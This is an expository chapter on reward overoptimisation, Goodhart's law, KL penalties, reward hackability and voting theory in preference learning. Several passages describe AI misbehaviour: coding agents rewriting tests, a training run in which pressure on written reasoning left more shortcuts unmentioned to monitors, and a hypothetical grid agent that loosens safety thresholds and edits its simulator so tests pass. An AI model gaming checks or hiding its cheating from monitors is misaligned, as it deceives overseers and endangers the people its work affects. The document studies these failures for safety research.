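Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses. As n grows, best-of-n sampling approaches always giving the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. In the three-response example with reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the best of 16 is A 97% of the time, and the true divergence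 is 1.47 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula.

The error comes from drawing the same response more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = 0.00001, that is less than 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers, which almost never repeat word for word, but can be badly wrong for prompts that ask for a number or a single word.

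### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve when plotted against d = √KL. With the initial policy's score set to zero, the curves are

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. The coefficient a sets the initial rise and b the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). (The second formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

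Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score is 0.99 at n = 16 and 1.25 at n = 1,000, which is almost exactly the peak. By n = 60,000 it has dropped to 1.16, even though the proxy score is still rising.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and then found that it also fit results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit alone, because many curves could fit data like these.

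Larger proxies did better. Both a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters, so the peak could be predicted from smaller models. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

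Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and far more before that score began to fall. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores made the two methods look much more alike. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised, because a policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, or change its behaviour greatly with a small, well-chosen step.

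At any given distance from the initial policy, runs with a KL penalty had about the same gold score as runs without one, but a higher proxy score. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, which ending training early would also have done. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

A gold reward model is an imperfect substitute for people. Gao and colleagues note that reward models can make correlated errors, so a proxy may resemble the gold model more than it would resemble human judgement. The experiment also leaves out the annotators' own mistakes, covered in the previous section, which a policy can also exploit.

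### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Why should the true reward fall, instead of just rising more slowly? Write the proxy score as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Suppose first that V and X are independent, and that both follow the standard normal distribution. Among responses with a proxy score of c, the probability of a true reward v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(c − v)²/2).

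This is symmetric around v = c/2, so on average half of a high score is true reward and half is error. If the variances differ, the average share of true reward is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). Either way, a higher proxy score means a higher true reward on average.

Extreme values are much more likely when the error has a heavy tail. The last column of the table uses such an error, with density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), which also has a variance of 1.

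| Proxy score | Average true reward, normal error | Average true reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the true reward rises and then falls back towards its average of 0. A normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, but this error does so about once in 5,000. A response with a score of 10 is therefore almost always an ordinary response with a very large error. The true reward falls back only if the error has a heavier tail than the true reward. If both had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the true reward would again make up half of a high score on average.

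The normal case also explains why the gold score at first rises in proportion to √KL. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), up to a constant. If V and X are standard normal, this raises the average of each by 1/β, and each increase adds 1/(2β²) nats of KL divergence. The total divergence is 1/β², so the true reward rises by √KL. A perfect proxy would raise it by √(2KL), because all of the divergence would come from raising V. Both curves keep rising, so independent normal errors cannot fully explain what Gao and colleagues saw.

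### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. By their definition, a reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−kx), for every positive k. The theorem says that if the proxy reward of the reference policy's responses has a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any M and any ε above 0 there is a policy with

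average proxy reward > M and KL divergence from the reference < ε.

M can be as large as we like and ε as small as we like. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference can earn hardly more true reward than the reference does. So the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high with essentially no real improvement.

The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of responses on the same side of the threshold. The average reward rises by about c or more, since a fraction c/t of responses now have a reward of at least t. For large t, the KL divergence is about

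(c/t) × ln((c/t)/P(reward > t)).

With a heavy tail, −ln P(reward > t) grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero.

Suppose c = 10 and the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the policy gives a response with such a reward 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats, and the average reward rises by as much. If the chance is instead e⁻ᵗ, which is not a heavy tail, the divergence is about 10 nats for both thresholds.

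The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence and the proxy reward would both grow, in which case the true reward might grow too. They also point out that bounding the reward prevents the problem. But capping a reward can distort the objective. For example, a trading system with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a huge profit to a large one.

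### What real reward models look like

To find out whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

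Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. This is the opposite of what a heavy tail would produce, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

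If the errors are light-tailed, the most likely explanation for overoptimisation is that they depend on the true reward. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data to score longer answers higher, and keeps doing so even when extra length no longer helps. Suppose an answer of ℓ hundred words has a true reward of 4ℓ − ℓ², which is highest at 200 words. Most answers in the training data are close to 100 words long, where this curve is close to the line 2ℓ + 1, so the reward model learns the line.

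| Length in words | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 400 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Here the error is (ℓ − 1)², so beyond 200 words it grows as the true reward falls. Training that raises the proxy reward by lengthening answers first improves them, then makes them worse than they were at the start. This decline does not require a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for Gao's results, but they cannot rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

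### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable for a given prompt, the policy is in effect picking the best of about 2pM candidates. The average of the highest of N normal variables is at most s√(2 ln N) above the mean. Combining this with the limit that the KL divergence imposes gives

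gain in true reward ≤ s √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The researchers also prove that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit. The formula suggests stopping at a KL divergence of ln(1 + 2pM), because optimising further cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For example, if p is 1%, this threshold is 4.1 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only about 45%.

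They tested the prediction in an updated version of Gao's experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M.

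The evidence is therefore strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. A curve in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and fit slightly better than the square root when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. The study also used a gold model instead of people, and selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns about the responses the policy now produces. From their reinforcement learning curve, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into k equal rounds and fitting a new reward model before each one would raise the final gold score by b d ln k. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it.

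A designer can use an ensemble of several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose three models give one response scores of 5, 1 and 0, and another response scores of 2, 2 and 1. The first response has the higher average (2 against 1.67), but a cautious designer who ranks responses by their lowest score would choose the second (1 against 0). Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share, such as a preference for length that they learned from the same annotators.

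In a more mathematical approach, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour, and that nothing is known about them elsewhere. Their method, ORPO, penalises the square root of the chi-squared (χ²) divergence between the policy's visit counts and the reference policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and maximise the return under the worst true reward consistent with ρ.

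They obtain a formula for this worst case. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then

ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × E,

where E is an unknown reward that has the same average and standard deviation and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward. The worst E is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference for reasons unrelated to the proxy. The squared size of the whole shift in visit counts is χ², of which m² is in the direction of the proxy, so the guaranteed improvement is

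ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²).

In the three-response example, suppose the proxy rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the reference is uniform, and the true rewards have the same average and spread as the proxy rewards. The table gives the guarantee converted back to the original units.

| Policy | Guaranteed gain if ρ = 0.8 | Guaranteed gain if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.45 | 0 |
| A, B, C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

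When ρ is 0.5, the true rewards might be 1, 2 and 0, so that B is better than A. A policy that always answers A then gains nothing over the reference, while the more cautious policy still gains 0.20. Optimising harder is worthwhile when the proxy is better.

In tests on five simulated environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO. Its main difficulty is that the designer must choose ρ without observing the true reward. It also gives no guarantee for behaviour that the reference policy never produces, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

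### Tests, rubrics and hidden shortcuts

Test results and rubric scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails and the theorem on KL penalties doesn't apply to them, but policies still exploit them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases such as coding agents that rewrite the tests and models that reach the right answer with invented reasoning. Rubric scores are also subject to the weaknesses of the AI judge that assigns them.

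The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows when this is likely to be a problem. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to any solution that passes its tests, and the reference policy cheats on 0.1% of its attempts. Optimisation multiplies the probabilities of honest solutions and cheats by the same factor, because both score 1. If the reference policy solves a problem honestly on 10% of its attempts, honest solutions remain 100 times as common as cheats. If it solves a harder problem honestly only once in a million attempts, cheats remain 1,000 times as common as honest solutions, and with β = 0.1 the best policy cheats on 96% of its attempts.

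Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for cheating. If developers penalise the cheating they find there, the penalty becomes part of the proxy reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training puts pressure on the written reasoning itself. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

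During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

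## When is an imperfect reward safe to optimise?

Before training starts, a designer would like to know whether a proxy can lead a policy astray at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this question precise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with

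J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the expected return. A training run that moves from π to π′ looks like progress but makes the policy worse. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

### Paying for some of the rooms

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward in the table lists the values of the three rooms in that order.

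| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

A designer can sometimes leave out a room or ignore small differences in value, but only if what the proxy leaves out matters less than what it includes.

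The two safe rows also depend on the robot never randomising. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, as in the first row. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else scores 0.6 on average on both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. The first robot scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable once randomising is allowed.

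### Why almost every pair is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it.

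Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Expected return is linear in these counts, so the policies with the same proxy return as a given policy lie on a flat surface through its point, with higher proxy return on one side and lower on the other. The true reward has its own flat surface through the same point. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the surrounding space into four wedges, and in one of them the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. This wedge extends to the point itself, so even a tiny step can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

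The pair can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide. If both returns rise on the same side, the two rewards rank all policies the same way, because the returns are linear. If they rise on opposite sides, any change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return.

In the three-response example, suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 2, 1.5 and 0. Both rank A above B above C. If the responses start out equally likely, moving 6 percentage points of probability from A to B and 4 from C to B raises the expected proxy reward by 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03 but lowers the expected true reward by 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02.

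Considering only good policies does not help, because the policies within any fixed distance of the proxy's optimum also contain an open set. With the same two rewards, compare a policy that answers B 3% of the time with one that answers C 1% of the time, where both otherwise answer A. The first policy is better under the proxy, falling 0.015 short of the best reward while the second falls 0.02 short, but it is worse under the true reward, where the shortfalls are 0.03 and 0.02. The same theorem covers nearly deterministic policies.

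Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is almost certain to be hackable with respect to people's broader values. They recommend training a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

### Finite sets, and a missing condition

If there are finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. One way to find one is to gradually change the true reward into its opposite. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse. The reward at the first tie treats some policies as equal that the true reward distinguishes, but it does not reverse the order of any pair. For example, suppose a chatbot must choose one of three responses and always give it, and the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Rewards of 2, 2 and 0 are then such a proxy.

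*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, each policy's return is a constant plus its position on the line times a single number that depends on the reward. The policies rank in one order if that number is positive, in the reverse order if it is negative, and equally if it is zero. The first tie is therefore between all the policies, which makes the resulting proxy useless. This happens with any two policies, and with the three policies for the dirty room in the background section, because the coin-tossing robot's visit counts are a weighted average of the other two robots'.

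The correction is small, and the condition usually holds. A more serious limitation is that finite sets of policies allow little simplification. Skalse and colleagues analysed an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of these policies. For each of the 12, there is exactly one pair of policies that a simpler proxy can treat as equal without making all four equal.

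### Errors about the world

A system can also go wrong by planning with an inaccurate world model, a learned estimate of the transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two sets of transition probabilities exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The geometric proof above does not apply here because changing the transition probabilities changes the visit counts.

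The new proof uses the direction in which each model's expected return rises fastest as the action probabilities change. If these directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one return and lower the other. If they agree throughout an open set of policies, they agree everywhere, because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere else. The two models then rank all policies the same way. This argument also gives another proof of the theorem about rewards. But the positive result for finite sets has no counterpart for world models, and in some tasks every world model ranks the policies the same way.

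The paper then asks how large the disagreement can be. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and the world model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability of the next state. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), the effective planning horizon. If the two models disagree about a pair of policies, the smaller of the two differences in return is at most

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.19 for γ = 0.8 and 0.83 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99 it is 49.7, about half of the largest possible return. The bound is tight, so a world model that is 99% accurate can be nearly harmless for short-term planning and very misleading for long-term planning.

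### How much is lost

Hackability is a worst-case notion. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and even if no training run would visit those policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability therefore does not tell us whether the policy that results from training will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. It is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. They consider such accidental success very unlikely, and give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

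*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of hacking that is closer to practice. It assumes, as the paper's method ORPO does, that the proxy correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true return lower than the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The correlation broke down under optimisation there and in tests on pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. In all four settings, penalising the change in visit counts gave a better true return than the base policy. The definition ignores small mistakes that still leave the policy better than the base policy, and it leads to guarantees like the one by Liu and colleagues in the previous section.

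### From training error to regret

A designer can measure a reward model's error on data like its training data, but low training error does not guarantee low regret, as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues states. A short calculation shows why, and in what sense a low enough error does guarantee low regret.

Let e be the root-mean-square difference between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution. For a policy π, let w(y) be the probability of response y under π divided by its probability in the training data. Averaging the reward error over π's responses is the same as averaging w times the error over the training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

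|learned return − true return| ≤ C(π) × e, where C(π) = √(average of w² over the training data).

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a bound of this kind, with C(π) as a "coverage coefficient" that measures how far the policy has moved from the data. Now let π̂ be the best policy for the learned reward and π* the best for the true one. The learned reward ranks π̂ at least as high as π*, so π̂ can be worse only because of errors in the two returns, and

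regret of π̂ ≤ (C(π̂) + C(π*)) × e.

If every response has probability at least p in the training data, then C is at most 1/√p for every policy, so a small enough e guarantees low regret.

The guarantee is weak because p can be tiny. In the three-response example, suppose one training response in 10,000 is C and the rest are split equally between A and B. The reward model is right about A and B but gives C a reward of 3 instead of 0. Its root-mean-square error is √(9/10,000) = 0.03, and its correlation with the true reward on the training data is 0.998. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always answers C and has a regret of 2. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 with these data, e would have to be below about 0.001. For a language model with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, at least one response has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so a guarantee for all policies would require an error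 of around 10⁻²³⁵.

A KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near the data. If the reference policy produced the training responses and the learned rewards span a range R, the formula for the best penalised policy implies that no response becomes more than e^(R/β) times as likely (here e is the base of natural logarithms). This limits C(π). The penalty leaves the reward model's errors as they were, though, and the result depends heavily on β:

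| Policy | Probability of C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01% | 1.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.04% | 1.73 |
| β = 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.94 |
| β = 0.1 | 81.5% | 0.37 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0 |

By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the last two rows are hacking and the two above them are not.

### Stopping at the right wall

Another way to limit the loss is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* shows when to stop, given an upper bound on the distance between the proxy and the true reward. This distance is the angle between the two canonicalised rewards, which is a form of STARC distance.

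Suppose options A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards 1, 2 and 0, and training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Training first moves probability from C to B. When C's probability reaches zero, the policy is at the boundary of the set of possible policies and has to change direction, so training then moves probability from A to B.

| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
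|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| At the wall | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The angle between these rewards is 60°. As long as it is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Each wall turns the path further from that direction, and eventually following the path may lower the true reward. This produces the rise and fall of Goodhart's law without heavy tails or errors in the data.

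Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy, and suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. The stopping rule ends training when some reward within that range would decrease along the path. This happens exactly when φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. The designer can calculate cos φ by dividing the proxy's gain per unit of distance in visit counts by the proxy's length. In the example, cos φ is 1 before the wall and 0.5 after it. With θ = 60°, sin θ is 0.87, so training stops at the wall, where the true reward is highest.

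The experiments used grids, trees and random environments, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Drops were less severe for systems with a shorter planning horizon. Early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle would fall. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the wall would have lost a third of a point unnecessarily.

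The designer also needs a valid θ. The designer can estimate it by having experts judge a sample of behaviour, but if the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Exact visit counts are also impractical to compute for large systems.

### How much information a safe reward needs

These results limit the loss for policies that stay close to a starting point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the opposite case, an agent capable enough to find the best possible policy for its proxy. Their rewards are "consequentialist", meaning they score only the outcome (the whole history of what happens) and not the actions that led to it.

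They give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise the proxy reward but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

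Their model has three main definitions:

- The proxy is any reward function that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Given the true reward, it contains no further information about the environment.
- Information is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. It is a lower bound on the length in bits of any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy.
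- Catastrophe is performance below a threshold V† that lies between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, like a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there. The lower baseline, V̄, is what a capable agent achieves by optimising a reward unrelated to the true one.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that which outcomes the agent can attain has nothing to do with which are good. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the possible environments, for the outcome where this chance is highest. Avoiding catastrophe then requires

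information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ q).

Here q is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at the lower baseline. The KL divergence, in bits, is between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Divide the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which the agent will be able to reach. The designer does not know which, so the proxy's favourite outcome in every group needs to be safe. Raising the chance that a favourite is safe from 0.1% to 90% takes at least

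0.9 log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.999) = 8.5 bits,

and a million groups need 8.5 million bits.

### Which assumptions matter

That is about one megabyte, roughly the text of a long book, and modern training datasets are far larger. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if the two factors are much larger. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte, only about one outcome in 2^(9 trillion) could be safe. This is conceivable if an outcome is a complete record of future data, since nearly all such records are meaningless noise.

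But people do not need terabytes to rule out noise. A short rule such as "the grid stays on" excludes almost all of it, because real preferences have patterns. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent, which removes these patterns, so what the designer says about one outcome gives no information about the others. Its conclusion depends heavily on this assumption.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes in known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. Now p is the chance that the agent can reach the most attainable group. They argue that p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or unattainable together. But if preferences depend on broad features of an outcome, a capable agent could probably reach some outcome in most groups. Then p would be near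 1, and the requirement in the simplified case would fall from 8.5 million bits to about 8.5.

The conclusion also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. An agent that asks questions and keeps updating its reward needs a plan only for the environment it encounters, rather than every environment it might have encountered. A later section covers agents that remain uncertain about their objective. Marklund and colleagues note that most current systems learn for a limited time and then run with fixed parameters, so they may not optimise any outcome-based reward after deployment.

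Finally, the agent has to be extremely capable. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting its optimisation can make even a very uninformative proxy useful. They penalise the agent by β times the KL divergence of its policy from an even mixture of the best policies available without any information. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing at most that much information and a value of β for which the agent beats the upper baseline, provided that some of the policies in the mixture may turn out to be better than others. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", guarantees that a good β exists but does not give the designer a way to find it. In the coverage example above, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 changed the policy from the best in the table to one worse than the reference.

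## Many annotators, one reward: voting theory inside preference learning

The previous sections compared a learned reward with a single true one. When people want different things, there is no single true reward, and fitting one reward to everybody's comparisons is a way of combining their preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has examined such methods since the eighteenth century.

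### The majority's favourite comes second

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Unlike the people in the section on mistakes, they always choose the response they rank higher. A therefore wins a majority vote against either B or C, with 60% each time. Now suppose developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair and fit a Bradley–Terry reward to them.

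| Response | Share of wins against A | Against B | Against C | Expected wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

The fitted reward puts B first. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of people prefer B.

Fitting the rewards makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so it also has more actual wins. The rewards therefore rank responses by expected wins, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to Zermelo's 1929 paper.

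B's lead depends on C, which is nobody's favourite. Without C, only the 60–40 vote between A and B remains, and the fitted reward puts A ahead by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. With C included, if the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same source, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and that its critics think this rewards blandness. But developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule. Some take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which changes the rule to one that counts majority victories and is enough to put A first in this example.

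### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or how they interpret the instructions. Let u(y, z) be the utility of response y in context z. The probability that y beats y′ is the probability, over random contexts, that u(y, z) > u(y′, z), with ties counting as half. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a separate reward for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average probability of winning.

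This can differ greatly from ranking them by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose a paragraph about the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 50 units for the rest. On average it raises utility by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units, but it loses 80% of the comparisons.

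A better algorithm cannot solve this using the same data. If the paragraph were worth only 0.5 to the low-income students, the comparisons would be the same, but the average would be −0.7. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. The two orders agree when the hidden differences are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

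The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the first example, if just over a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's expected wins would fall below A's 1.2 and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In one version each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

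P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model can fit the 60–40 example almost perfectly. A has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, while B and C have values near 0 with almost no spread, and B is just ahead of C. The designer can now see that A divides people. Ranking by the mean puts A first, and ranking by a low percentile puts B first.

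The test used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model's training data did not show which standard applied to which comparison. The responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the two standards.

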